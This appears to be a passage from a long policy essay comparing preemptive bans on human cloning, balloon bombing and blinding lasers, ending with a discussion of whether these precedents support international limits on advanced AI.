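Within a year of the announcement of Dolly the sheep, governments agreed that nobody should create cloned children, but they have never turned that agreement into a worldwide treaty. They were divided over research cloning, in which a cloned human embryo is made for cells or study, not to start a pregnancy. Several governments expected it to lead to new medical treatments.

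### One technique with two uses

Scientists cloned Dolly using somatic cell nuclear transfer, which moves the nucleus of a body cell into an egg. The nucleus contains nearly all of a cell's DNA.

1. A technician removes the nucleus from an unfertilised egg.
2. The technician places a body cell from the animal to be cloned against the emptied egg. Dolly's came from the udder of a six-year-old ewe.
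3. An electric pulse fuses the two cells and starts the egg dividing, as a sperm normally would.
4. After about a week the egg has become a blastocyst, a hollow ball of cells with a clump inside.
5. For reproductive cloning, someone transfers this embryo to a womb. For research cloning, a scientist removes the inner clump and grows it into stem cells, which can turn into any tissue of the body.

To make Dolly, Ian Wilmut's team fused 277 eggs with udder cells, and 29 developed far enough to transfer. The team put these into 13 ewes. One lamb was born alive, a success rate of about 0.4% per egg and 3.4% per transferred embryo.

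The first four steps are the same whatever the purpose, so a laboratory that becomes good at making cloned embryos for stem cells has learned much of what it would need to start a cloned pregnancy. A ban on reproductive cloning alone applies only at the fifth step, when the cloned embryo already exists, while a ban on all human cloning applies from the start but also stops the stem cell research.

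### What each rule binds

| Rule | What it forbids | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO declaration, 1997 | Reproductive cloning | None |
| Council of Europe protocol, 1998 | Creating a human being genetically identical to another | Binds the states that have ratified it |
| EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, 2000 | Reproductive cloning | Binding since 2009 on EU institutions, and on member states when they apply EU law |
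| UN declaration, 2005 | All human cloning that is incompatible with human dignity | None |
| National laws | Reproductive cloning, and in some countries research cloning too | Criminal or medical law within each country |

The World Health Organization also passed resolutions on cloning in 1997 and 1998. Langlois (2017) concludes in *The global governance of human cloning* that none of the international measures amounts to an absolute ban.

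The Council of Europe protocol is the only binding treaty devoted to the subject. By November 2025, 24 states had ratified it and nine more, including France, Italy and the Netherlands, had signed without ratifying, according to the Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025). Türkiye was the last to ratify, in 2017. Germany, Russia and the United Kingdom have never signed.

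The United Kingdom has a particular reason not to sign the protocol. Only states that have signed the parent convention may do so, and the convention forbids creating embryos for research, which British law allows.

The protocol largely leaves each country to decide whether to allow research cloning. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Additional Protocol* (1998) records that the drafters let each country define "human being". When the Netherlands signed, it declared that it understood the term to cover only people who have been born, so on its reading the ban does not cover a cloned embryo in a dish.

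Counts of national bans are old and approximate. The Center for Genetics and Society's undated *Human Cloning Policies* says about 46 countries have formally banned human cloning. A 2007 United Nations University report found that 50 UN members had laws against it and 140 did not, according to BioEdge's *UN group calls for ban on cloned babies*. The most recent firm figure is the 24 states bound by the protocol in November 2025. That is a minimum, because it leaves out countries outside the protocol that have their own bans, such as China, which made it a crime in 2021 to implant a cloned human embryo.

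The totals also depend on what counts as a ban. The Center for Genetics and Society lists India among the countries with legislation, but *Variations and voids*, a survey of national rules from 2004, found only guidelines there. Israel had a moratorium. Some laws are older than Dolly. Germany banned both kinds of cloning in 1990, and Iceland did so in May 1996, two months before her birth.

The United States has no federal law against human reproductive cloning. *Solones, Solo Reproduction and Vice* cites the Human Cloning Prohibition Act of 2003 as if it were in force, but the bill passed only the House of Representatives. According to the Center for Public Integrity, attempts to legislate stalled because members of Congress disagreed about research cloning. The Food and Drug Administration says nobody may try to clone a person without its permission, which it would refuse on safety grounds.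 Some states have their own bans. Federal money can't be used to create embryos for research, but in the mid-2000s *The New Atlantis* complained that privately funded work had no limits at all.

The United Kingdom's 1990 act on embryo research described an embryo as the product of fertilisation. Nuclear transfer, the technique used to create Dolly, doesn't involve fertilisation, so it was unclear whether the act covered it. *Using a moot to develop students’ understanding of human cloning* describes how the Pro-Life Alliance, which opposed cloning, asked the courts to declare that the act didn't apply. The High Court agreed in November 2001, which left reproductive cloning unregulated. Parliament, where a ban had broad support, outlawed it within three weeks. Higher courts later reversed the ruling.

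### The UN talks, 2001 to 2005

In 2001 France and Germany asked the UN for a treaty against reproductive cloning. That August several researchers told the US National Academy of Sciences that they planned to clone humans, as McMahon's *UN: Global Cloning Ban Will Take Time* (2001) reports. In December the General Assembly set up a committee to consider a treaty.

Germany banned research cloning at home but left it out of the proposal because it wanted a quick result. Christian Müch, a German legal adviser, called the narrow scope a "tactical consideration" in an interview quoted in C-Fam's *UN Begins Considering “Clone and Kill” Convention*. He said research cloning worried him too, but he wanted "to win the race against irresponsible scientists" first. C-Fam campaigns against all human cloning, so it had no reason to invent his defence of a partial ban.

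More than twenty governments, including some EU members, criticised the plan, according to C-Fam's *Franco-German Partial-Cloning Ban Faces Broad Opposition at UN*. Some feared that a treaty against only one use of cloning would imply approval of the other.

By autumn 2003 there were two rival proposals. Costa Rica's, with 45 sponsors including the United States, Italy and Spain, called for a treaty against all human cloning. Belgium's, with 14 sponsors including the United Kingdom, China and Japan, would have banned reproductive cloning and let each state set its own policy on cloning for research. Lorenzi's *Ban reproductive cloning, scientists urge UN* reported that 63 science academies took the same position as Belgium.

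On 6 November 2003 Iran, speaking for the Organization of the Islamic Conference, moved to postpone the debate for two years. The motion passed 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions. The United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning* lists how each country voted. France and Germany, which had asked for the treaty, voted to postpone, as did Belgium, the United Kingdom, China and Japan. The United States and Costa Rica voted against the motion. Supporters of a narrow ban probably feared losing a vote on its scope, and preferred no treaty for the time being to talks on a total ban. In December the General Assembly shortened the delay to one year.

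The two sides debated again in October 2004, in a session summarised by the United Nations (2004). The British ambassador said research cloning held "enormous promise" for treating serious degenerative conditions. He said that if the UN began work on a total ban, Britain would neither join the negotiations nor sign the result. South Korea's delegate hoped for treatments for diabetes, multiple sclerosis and spinal cord injuries. Japan, India, Cuba and Singapore also wanted to keep the research open.

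Costa Rica's foreign minister objected in principle to creating embryos in order to destroy them. He also argued that research cloning was unnecessary because stem cells from adults could cure the same diseases. In the price formula, his claim was that the substitute, S, was as good as research cloning, so states would give up nothing under a total ban. He added that permitting research would create the conditions for unscrupulous scientists to attempt reproductive cloning. Portugal's delegate thought nobody could enforce the line between research and reproductive cloning, and warned that researchers would pay poor women for their eggs.

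Belgium's delegate replied that a total ban would not attract the states whose laboratories mattered most. His draft let each government ban research cloning, suspend it or regulate it strictly, so a country could still have a total ban at home. China offered to drop its objection to rules on research cloning in the treaty. France, which had banned research cloning that August, supported Belgium because it saw no consensus for a wider treaty.

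Neither side could win broad support, and that winter both gave up on a treaty and began work on a declaration. The General Assembly adopted it on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Another 36 members were absent, according to The Washington Times (2005), so 44% of the UN's 191 members voted for it. The newspaper called the vote a victory for the Bush administration, which had worked for it behind the scenes.

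The declaration asks states to prohibit human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. A government that thinks research cloning respects human dignity can read this as permitting it. The United Kingdom, China, Japan, India, South Korea and France still voted against the declaration. Germany and Australia voted in favour, and Australia legalised research cloning the following year.

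UNESCO then spent years considering whether to try again. Its expert working group recommended a treaty in 2008, advised further dialogue instead in 2009, and returned to the idea of a treaty in 2010. At a meeting that October, Germany and Brazil said a treaty would be premature, and one of the experts asked why they had thought it timely in 2001. UNESCO dropped the subject in 2011. In 2015 its experts again called for a binding ban, and this time the states' committee called their recommendations "pertinent and timely". Langlois found that by 2017 nobody had begun drafting a treaty.

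### How a ban that cost nothing failed

Governments readily condemned reproductive cloning because almost none of them expected to gain from it, but they refused to give up research cloning when they thought it might cure diseases. Both responses fit the first view, that states agree to ban only what they don't want. The British refusal is particularly good evidence because the ambassador said publicly what his country would not give up and what it would do if others insisted.

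The narrow treaty's failure is harder to explain on the first view. Almost no government would have given up anything of value by accepting the treaty, and nearly all supported its content. But opponents of research cloning would have lost leverage, because alarm about cloned babies was their best means of getting a wider ban and a separate treaty would have eased that alarm. Since reproductive and research cloning share a technique, these opponents could reasonably argue that one agreement should cover both.

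Expectations about research cloning were also partly wrong. In February 2004, eight months before South Korea's delegate spoke of the potential of research cloning, the Korean scientist Hwang Woo-suk announced that he had made stem cells from a cloned human embryo. A university investigation later found that he had fabricated his data, and the journal *Science* retracted his papers in January 2006. That year the Japanese scientist Shinya Yamanaka added four genes to ordinary mouse cells and turned them into cells very similar to embryonic stem cells. He did the same with human cells in 2007. His method needs no eggs or embryos, so Costa Rica's 2004 position on substitutes was closer to the truth than it had seemed, although it referred to a different kind of cell.

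Yamanaka's discovery should have made a treaty easier if medical value had been the only obstacle, but the UNESCO talks, which began two years after his first result, still failed. In 2011 the outgoing chair of the expert committee said that consensus would always be impossible because the underlying dispute was about the moral status of the early embryo. Some states refused a total ban because of the expected payoff, but the narrow ban also failed, in large part because of the other bloc's moral objection.

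### From false claims to cloned monkeys

The first people to openly challenge the ban gave no evidence for their claims. In December 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to the Raelian religious movement, announced the birth of a cloned girl but never let independent scientists test her DNA. The Italian doctor Severino Antinori claimed to have started cloned pregnancies, also without proof. These announcements did more to push governments to pass laws than to weaken existing ones.

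At the time, cloned human embryos usually stopped growing after a few divisions. In 2013 Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in Oregon grew them to the blastocyst stage and made stem cells from them, partly by adding caffeine, which kept the eggs from starting to develop too soon. Other scientists repeated this in 2014 with cells from adults, including a 75-year-old man. From then on, step four was feasible in humans, and only the pregnancy remained untried.

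Experiments on monkeys are the best guide to how attempts to clone humans would turn out. In 2018 a team in Shanghai announced the first monkeys cloned by the method used for Dolly the sheep, two long-tailed macaques called Zhong Zhong and Hua Hua. In 2024 scientists in China reported a cloned rhesus monkey, ReTro, that had survived for more than two years.

| Experiment | Source of the nucleus | Embryos transferred | Surrogate mothers | Pregnancies | Live births |
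|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-tailed macaques, 2018 | Fetal cells | 79 | 21 | 6 | 2, both healthy |
| Long-tailed macaques, 2018 | Adult cells | 181 | 42 | 22 | 2, both soon died |
| Rhesus monkey, 2024 | Fetal cells | 11 | 7 | 2 | 1, healthy |

The second row is the most relevant to humans because copying a living adult requires adult cells. If a clinic got the same results with 42 women, about half would become pregnant, but no living child would result.

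The 2024 result looks better because the scientists made 113 embryos and selected from them, and because they replaced each embryo's outer layer, which forms most of the placenta. Many cloned embryos fail because the placenta develops badly, so the team put the inner cells of each cloned embryo inside the outer layer of an embryo made by ordinary fertilisation. In people, each attempt would require taking apart a second, normal embryo.

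### Why there are no cloned children

*Legal, ethical and moral dilemma of human cloning* (Lin, September 2026) states that nobody has ever successfully cloned a person. It also describes the practice as banned or restricted globally, which overstates the law. In *‘A real mystery’*, Greely (2020) asked why nobody had announced an attempt since scientists proved that human embryos could be cloned, even though many countries had never banned reproductive cloning. The bans, weak demand and the risk to the child could each explain this, but we can't tell which did from the absence of births alone.

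Comparable procedures show that the law isn't enough to stop a determined doctor. In 2016 the New York fertility specialist John Zhang announced the birth of a boy whose mother risked passing on a fatal disease. To avoid this, Zhang's team had moved the nucleus of her egg into another woman's egg, from which the nucleus had been removed. The transfer requires much the same skill as the first steps of cloning. American rules did not allow the procedure, so the team did part of the work in Mexico. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos, against Chinese regulations. A court sentenced him to three years in prison.

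Both men had a method that was likely to produce a living child from a modest number of eggs and women. A doctor who tried cloning, by contrast, would have to recruit dozens of women for pregnancies that would mostly end in miscarriage, and any child might die soon after birth. So many failures would also be hard to keep secret.

Demand is harder to judge. Companies already clone dogs, cats and horses, and some people pay about $50,000 for a copy of a dog they loved. Some parents would presumably want a copy of a dead child. Donated eggs or sperm are enough for most infertile people, but a couple who have neither eggs nor sperm and insist on a genetic link to one of them have no good alternative to cloning yet. A small market could probably support a clinic if the method worked.

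Risk therefore seems the best single explanation for the absence of cloned children. It discourages both doctors and parents, even in countries without a ban. The laws probably help, because most people with the necessary skill work in countries that would prosecute them or revoke their licences. But the ban hasn't yet been tested against a method that works well. If cloning monkeys became about as reliable as ordinary fertility treatment and there were still no cloned children, law and weak demand would become much more convincing explanations.

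### The case for allowing it

Defenders of reproductive cloning cite reproductive freedom and the needs of infertile people. They also argue that cloning doesn't harm the resulting child, who would not otherwise exist, and that a life with some difficulties is still worth having. Critics reply that a doctor who knows most attempts will fail is acting recklessly, even if no particular child has grounds for complaint.

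Other objections would remain even if cloning were safe. The Council of Europe's explanatory report says cloning lets someone else decide a person's genetic make-up and treats the child as an instrument. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whom Lin discusses, argued that people who know someone else designed them can't see themselves as the sole authors of their lives. Parents might also expect a clone to repeat the original's life.

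The usual reply to these objections is that identical twins share their genes and still become different people. This answers the claim that genes fix a person's character. It answers the worry about expectations less well, because twins grow up together, whereas a clone would be born after someone whose life was already known. But ambitious parents also burden ordinary children with expectations, and governments don't forbid those parents to have children.

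Langlois notes that people on both sides mostly agree that trying to clone a human now would be unethical because of the danger to mother and child. This agreement makes the ban look more secure than it is. If cloning became safe, governments would have to defend the ban on grounds of dignity and identity alone, which some members of UNESCO's expert committee found unconvincing in 2011. The European protocol would be easier to defend than most rules, because its drafters based it primarily on human dignity.

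### Proposals that come close to cloning

Newer techniques could offer some of what people might want from cloning without breaking the laws against it. In September 2025 Mitalipov's team described a way to make human eggs from skin cells. It begins with the same nuclear transfer as cloning, but the scientists then prompt the egg to discard half of the skin cell's 46 chromosomes so that a sperm can supply the other half. They made 82 such eggs, and about 9% of those they fertilised reached the blastocyst stage, all with chromosome abnormalities. If the method succeeds, a child born from it will have two genetic parents and so will not be a clone. People without eggs will then have a substitute for cloning, which will reduce the payoff from cloning.

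*Solones, Solo Reproduction and Vice* (2025) considers reproduction in which one person supplies the cells for both the egg and the sperm. The child would have a single genetic parent but would not be a copy, because making eggs and sperm shuffles the genes. Laws in Australia and Singapore define a cloned embryo partly by the absence of fertilisation, so they don't cover this method. The risk of inherited disease is high. If the parent carries one faulty copy of a gene that causes disease only when both copies are faulty, the child has a one in four chance of inheriting two. With three such genes inherited independently, the chance of at least one disease is about 58%.

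A proposal for growing organs would test the cloning bans more directly. In March 2025 Greely and two Stanford colleagues, Carsten Charlesworth and Hiromitsu Nakauchi, suggested growing "bodyoids", human bodies that could never think or feel pain. Scientists would start from stem cells, alter the genes so that no brain capable of consciousness developed, and grow the body in an artificial womb, which did not exist when they wrote. If the cells came from a patient, the organs should match that patient's immune system.

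Whether making a bodyoid would count as reproductive cloning depends on terms that the 1998 protocol left undefined. Under the Dutch reading, a body that is never born is not a human being, so the ban would not apply. A country that regards an embryo as a human being could conclude that it does. The protocol is also unclear about edited genes, which would matter because a bodyoid's genes would differ from the patient's.

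Cloning human bodies for their organs could have a much larger payoff than cloning children. More than 100,000 people in the United States are waiting for an organ, and many die before they receive one. Governments that expected this benefit would have the same reason to resist a ban as the United Kingdom and South Korea had in 2004, while those that objected to using human bodies this way would have reason to insist on one.

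## Two early bans whose subject arrived: bombs from balloons and blinding lasers

The cloning ban hasn't yet been tested by a method that works well. Two weapons bans have come closer to such a test. In 1899 governments agreed not to drop bombs from balloons, and twelve years later a pilot bombed troops from an aeroplane. In 1995 they banned lasers designed to blind soldiers. By then a Chinese company was advertising one, and the US Army had just ordered a rifle-mounted laser that could burn a retina from 900 metres.

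### A ban that lasted five years

Early balloons were poorly suited to bombing because they drifted with the wind. When Austria sent paper balloons carrying explosives against Venice in 1849, some blew back and exploded over the Austrian forces, according to the Lieber Institute's *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration* (2026).

At the Hague peace conference of 1899, a subcommission voted almost unanimously for a permanent ban on dropping bombs from balloons. A week later Captain William Crozier of the United States, who had voted for the ban, proposed limiting it to five years. William Hull's history *The Two Hague Conferences* gives his speech at length. Crozier said that nobody could steer the balloons of the day, so their bombs would fall "like useless hailstones" on soldiers and civilians alike. But he argued that a balloon that could be steered might one day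 strike the decisive point on a battlefield and shorten a war. He added that nobody had any experience of such a weapon, and that governments could renew the ban later if the weapon had not improved.

A Russian proposal for a ten-year ban failed, and the conference unanimously adopted a five-year ban. The ICRC's *Declaration (IV,1), to Prohibit, for the Term of Five Years, the Launching* shows that the ban also covered "other new methods of a similar nature". It applied only to wars between the parties.

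Because the ban had a time limit, parties gave up almost nothing by accepting it. They lost only what balloons could do in the next few years, and would be free to use any advances once the ban expired.

The ban applied during one major war. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives*, it was in force from 4 September 1900 to 4 September 1905. Russia and Japan were parties, and they fought each other from February 1904 until the day after it expired. Neither appears to have dropped bombs from a balloon, but this is weak evidence that the ban worked, since neither had a balloon that would have been much use for bombing.

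### The countries with airships refuse to renew it

By the second Hague conference, in 1907, engineers had learned to steer balloons. During the conference, delegates heard that a German airship had flown at 30 miles an hour and that the French prime minister had spent two hours flying around Paris in the airship *La Patrie*.

Belgium proposed another five-year ban, and Britain persuaded the conference to extend it until the end of a third peace conference. The vote was 29 to 8, with 7 abstentions. France, Germany and Russia were among the eight against, though Germany had been willing to accept a ban if every country did. Japan abstained, explaining that it saw little use in binding itself towards some powers when it would still have to prepare for air warfare against the others.

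The Dutch Treaty Database lists 27 signatories to the 1907 *Declaration prohibiting the discharge of projectiles and explosives from balloons*. Britain and the United States were the only great powers that ratified it, and France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia never signed. The declaration stopped applying to a war once a non-party joined, so it would not have applied in a general European war.

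The American lawyer Arthur Kuhn thought the 1899 ban had succeeded largely because aircraft had made so little progress. He believed France, Germany and Italy later opposed the ban because each had gained a lead in aviation.

### Why Britain changed its position

Britain moved in the opposite direction. In 1899 Lord Wolseley, the head of the British Army, wanted to explore dropping bombs from balloons, because better weapons could make up for a small army. Britain did not join that year's declaration. By 1907 it had hardly any military aircraft and feared that other countries' airships would threaten its naval supremacy. Its delegate, Lord Reay, argued that land and sea were enough for war and that it should be kept out of the air.

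In the example from the second view, the winner of an arms race gains 6 and the loser loses 10. At even odds, each country expects to lose 2, so both prefer a ban. If news then lowers one country's chance of winning to 30%, that country expects to lose 5.2 and wants a ban more than before. The same news raises its rival's chance to 70%, so the rival expects to gain 1.2 and refuses the ban.

The race still leaves the two countries worse off by a combined 4, so the weaker one could offer the stronger one a concession elsewhere in return for its consent and still come out ahead. The delegates don't seem to have attempted such a trade over airships. Britain's support therefore helped to pass a declaration but couldn't bring in the countries Britain most wanted to restrain.

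Britain was on the other side of a similar dispute about expanding, or "dum-dum", bullets, which it manufactured in India. Other governments supported banning them in 1899 partly because they expected the ban to hurt mainly Britain. The British delegate said colonial wars required the bullets. Britain accepted the ban in 1907 because it was worried about its reputation, although some of its officers still wanted the bullets. A state can therefore give up a weapon it finds useful, but Britain was under pressure from most other powers and still had ordinary bullets.

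### Bombing begins, and the rules return

On 1 November 1911 Giulio Gavotti, an Italian pilot, dropped small bombs by hand on Ottoman positions in Libya. The attack broke neither declaration, because the first had expired, Italy hadn't signed the second, and the Ottoman Empire had signed but not ratified it. By the end of the First World War, all the major belligerents had bombed enemy cities.

The ban expired on schedule in 1905, six years before anyone bombed an enemy from an aeroplane, and most countries with advanced aircraft programmes then refused to renew it. This contradicts Jensen's description of it as a ban on an effective weapon that "did not survive the onslaught of war".

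A permanent ban would probably not have held either. The 1899 conference also banned shells whose purpose was to spread poisonous gas, and set no time limit. The United States refused to sign because no working gas shell existed yet, so nobody could say whether it would be more or less cruel than other weapons. Germany and France accepted the ban, and both used gas in the First World War. The comparison isn't exact, because Germany's first large gas attack, in 1915, used cylinders, which the wording didn't cover, though gas shells soon followed.

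Attempts to restrict bombing continued after each failure:

- *1907.* At France's suggestion, the Hague rules on land warfare forbade attacks on undefended towns "by any means whatsoever", which included bombing from the air.
- *1923.* Jurists drafted rules against bombing meant to terrorise civilians, but governments never adopted them.
- *1932–34.* The United States proposed abolishing bombers altogether at a disarmament conference. Other governments rejected this, partly because a country could turn its civil aircraft into bombers.
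- *1977.* An additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions set detailed rules on attacking targets on land from the air.

These rules restricted what an air force could attack but left it free to use aircraft. They had some influence even when they were weak. In 1915 France defended its first large raid on German factories by saying that the factories were making poison gas. In the 1930s the League of Nations used the unadopted 1923 rules to condemn the bombing of Spain and China. A Tokyo court treated the same rules as customary law in 1963, when it considered the atomic bombings.

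This supports the argument that early law can supply material for later law. But the later law took seven decades to arrive. In the meantime, the original ban did little to protect anyone, and the air forces of the Second World War destroyed whole cities.

The 1907 declaration is still formally in force because the third peace conference never met, although the US War Department announced in 1942 that the declaration "is not binding and will not be observed". In 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian oil refineries with balloons that carried explosives and satellite navigation, so bombing from balloons may have become useful. The United States and China are parties to the declaration, but Ukraine and Russia are not. A US Air Force lawyer writing for the Lieber Institute wants the United States to withdraw formally so that it can use such balloons.

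### Lasers that were nearly ready

A laser can blind because the eye focuses the beam onto a small point on the retina, making the light about 100,000 times as intense. The burn kills that part of the retina, and bleeding can spread the damage. Binoculars make the injury worse because they collect more light. Doctors have no effective treatment.

Sweden and Switzerland proposed declaring it illegal to blind people with lasers in 1986, but most governments regarded the weapons as science fiction. Doswald-Beck, a Red Cross lawyer who took part in the campaign, describes in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) how the Red Cross tried to change their minds. It held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. In 1994 it published a brochure whose cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War, which gave campaigners a picture to show people before there were any laser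 victims.

In spring 1995 the Chinese company Norinco offered a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair in the Philippines. Its sales leaflet said that one major use was to "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes. According to Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), the device weighed about 33 kg and could injure eyes two to three kilometres away.

The United States had at least five laser weapons in prototype. It had sent two, Stingray and Dazer, to the 1991 Gulf War but hadn't used them. Of these weapons, the Army was closest to buying the Laser Countermeasure System, which fitted onto an M16 rifle. It planned to buy about 2,500, at $85,000 to $100,000 each. The system's official purpose was to disable optical equipment, but it could also blind people.

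### The American cancellation

The United States had been the only country to oppose a protocol openly at the last preparatory meeting, in January 1995. It changed its policy and cancelled the weapon within a few weeks that autumn:

1. On 31 August the Pentagon approved a $16.8 million contract for 50 of the rifle-mounted lasers and 25 training versions.
2. On 1 September Defense Secretary William Perry prohibited lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and supported negotiations on a ban.
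3. On 5 October the Pentagon ordered the Army to stop the programme.
4. On 13 October a conference in Vienna adopted the protocol.

Human Rights Watch had suspected that Perry chose his wording to protect the rifle-mounted laser, but the Pentagon cancelled the weapon. It told reporters it did so because the laser didn't fit the new policy against lasers intended to blind, and because the United States had a chance to stop such weapons from spreading.

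This is strong evidence that a ban influenced a weapons programme. The Army wanted the weapon enough to order it, and officials gave the proposed ban as a reason for giving it up. But the cancellation came eight days before the protocol existed, so the treaty itself didn't cause it. Negotiations, letters from members of Congress and pressure from campaigners had led the Pentagon to review its policy.

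The review also found little support for the weapon. Perry met few senior officers who thought blinding was useful or appropriate. Jan Lodal, a deputy under secretary of defense, said there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it. The United States therefore gave up a weapon that the Army wanted but the Pentagon's leaders didn't value much.

The United States also had reason to want other countries restrained, as Britain had in 1907. Experts advising the Red Cross thought that rich countries would have a monopoly on blinding lasers for at most 20 or 30 years. After that, American soldiers would have been exposed to them too.

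### What the protocol still allows

Article 1, in the United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), forbids using a laser designed to blind permanently, even if blinding is only "one of their combat functions". It also forbids transferring such a weapon to anyone. That leaves a good deal of freedom:

- A party may develop, make and store lasers designed to blind. Ten states wanted to ban production too, but four objected, saying that this would require verification and that there was no time to negotiate it.
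- It may use lasers to measure distances, guide weapons or disable optical equipment. If these blind someone incidentally, the protocol's ban doesn't apply, though armed forces must take feasible precautions.
- It may use lasers that dazzle people temporarily. A laser that only dazzles at one distance can blind permanently at a shorter one.

The ban protects "unenhanced" vision, meaning the naked eye or an eye with glasses or contact lenses, so it is unclear whether it covers a soldier looking through binoculars. Doswald-Beck argues that nobody could call blinding the soldier incidental, since the laser would leave the binoculars intact and injure only the person holding them. Her reading is sensible, but a government that wanted to use the weapon could argue that the wording allows it.

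The American delegation strongly influenced that wording. Even so, in 1995 the Pentagon cancelled a weapon that it could have defended under the text. A commenter on the political science blog Duck of Minerva underrates this when asking what state *wouldn't* sign a protocol that excuses accidental blinding.

### The record since 1995

The protocol entered into force in July 1998 and has 109 parties, according to an undated United Nations count. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* (2015) slightly overstates the ban's success when it says that countries have never produced blinding laser weapons or used them in armed conflict. Britain put a laser for dazzling pilots on warships in the early 1980s, Norinco had a weapon for sale, and US military intelligence thought it "highly probable" that lasers had injured eyes in the Iran–Iraq war. But all of this came before the protocol, and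 Norinco seems to have withdrawn its weapon afterwards.

Later complaints mostly concern harassment with lasers. In 2018 the United States said that lasers shone from near China's base in Djibouti had caused minor eye injuries to two American airmen. In 2023 the Philippines said that a Chinese coast guard ship had temporarily blinded some of a ship's crew. China denied wrongdoing in both cases. The United States and the Philippines did not report permanent blindness, so the incidents are not clear evidence of a breach.

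*China's LY-1 Laser Weapon under Protocol IV* (Hera, Daniel and Miftahur, 2026) examines how the protocol applies to China's new LY-1 laser. The protocol bans a laser only if it was designed at least partly to blind people permanently, so being able to blind isn't enough to make the LY-1 illegal. Its apparent purpose is to defend ships against drones and missiles.

Limited military value probably explains much of this good record. A laser gunner can't easily see whether the beam has hit or how far it has missed. In a battle between large armies, guided missiles can destroy a whole tank rather than just injure its gunner's eyes. Human Rights Watch made these points, and it had reason to play down the weapon's usefulness because it wanted a ban, but Perry's officers gave a similar assessment. The political scientist Charli Carpenter disagrees, writing on Duck of Minerva that blinding lasers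 had considerable military utility.

Medical experts estimated in 1990 that 25% to 50% of soldiers without eye protection would suffer laser damage in battle. If that is right, V was substantial, but the payoff could still have been small because guns, missiles and permitted lasers could achieve most of the same effects. Nobody has shown that this payoff later rose, so the protocol hasn't faced the kind of pressure that aviation put on the Hague declaration.

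### Comparing the two bans

| | Bombs from balloons | Blinding lasers |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value at signature | Low at the time, but possibly high once balloons could be steered | Low according to senior Pentagon officials, higher according to the Army's programme |
| Duration | Five years, then a renewal that the leading air powers rejected | No expiry date |
| Scope | All bombing from balloons or similar new craft | Use and transfer of lasers designed to blind |
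| Stigma | Concern about civilians, which colonial and total war overrode | Strong, because campaigners compared blinding with poison gas |
| Permitted substitutes | Artillery, which couldn't reach far behind the front | Guns, guided weapons, dazzling lasers and lasers aimed at equipment |
| Result | Widespread bombing by 1918 | No confirmed use in war since the ban |

Probably the most important difference is that aircraft could attack places no gun could reach, whereas an army without blinding lasers could still disable enemy soldiers in many other ways. The laser ban was also narrow enough to let armies keep the rangefinders and targeting lasers they relied on, which helped.

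Stigma may have had an effect of its own. Lodal said many people were uncomfortable with blinding whether or not it was legal, and Britain gave up expanding bullets partly to protect its reputation. But a weapon that few officers want is easier to condemn, so we can't tell how much of the restraint came from revulsion and how much from lack of interest.

Two cases aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations, because the bans differ in nearly every row of the table. The cases also weren't chosen at random. People remember the balloon ban because aerial bombing became so destructive, and campaigners cite the laser ban because it appears to have worked. The comparison leaves out proposals that never became treaties and weapons that governments abandoned without a treaty.

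## Whether these precedents support a ban on advanced AI

Matthijs Maas collected his cases of abandoned technologies to find out whether governments and companies could hold back from building advanced AI systems if they were too dangerous. In his Verfassungsblog essay, he argues that pessimists underestimate the chance of restraint, because the historical record is "better than would be expected from the perspective of rational interests".

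His cases include Japan's shoguns, who banned firearms for about 250 years, and English investors, who stayed out of mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. In a case involving AI itself, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ended a ten-year programme to build "machines that think" in the early 1990s and moved the money to applied computing. DARPA could do this alone because it funded the programme. Many companies and governments now pay for AI research, so no single funder could stop it.

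Maas accepts that the features he links to past restraint, such as a long wait for any profit, are weaker or missing in AI. He recommends restraint as a backup strategy and doesn't predict that it would succeed.

### Means, motive and opportunity

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an AI safety researcher who posts as TsviBT on the forum LessWrong, made the comparison more directly. His list of things that states had banned before anyone did them has the four main bans, along with military bases on the Moon, national claims in Antarctica, missiles that fly part of an orbit and, more doubtfully, blinding lasers. He called it "very shallow research", and two entries don't fit, because several countries had claimed parts of Antarctica before the 1959 treaty and the Soviet Union had deployed partial-orbit missiles before SALT II.

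Another user replied that a crime needs means, motive and opportunity, and suspected that each of the banned activities lacked at least one. The user also asked how many of the bans had held after the activity became very practical or profitable. Others argued that submarines already served the purpose of orbital missiles, and that an army without blinding lasers could shoot people instead.

Benson-Tilsen agreed that some of his examples lacked one or more of the three. He defended others, noting that blinding lasers were already on sale and that governments had nearly agreed on rules for Antarctic mining before they banned it. But the critics were mostly right about motive. The lasers are the better example because the US Army had ordered some, but the Pentagon's leaders saw little use for them. The motive to mine Antarctica was as weak in 1991 as in 1988.

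He also said he was not claiming that an AI ban would be easy or closely comparable to past cases. He wrote that a serious study might conclude that "nothing remotely like a preemptive AGI ban has ever happened". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across all mental tasks.

### The proposals and the treaties they cite

Since September 2025 campaigners and researchers have published several proposals for international limits on AI. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urges governments to agree by the end of 2026, less than four weeks from now, on things that AI must never do or be used for. One example is handing the decision to launch nuclear weapons to an AI system. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, as did 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. The campaign doesn't endorse any particular red line, which made such broad support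 easier to win.

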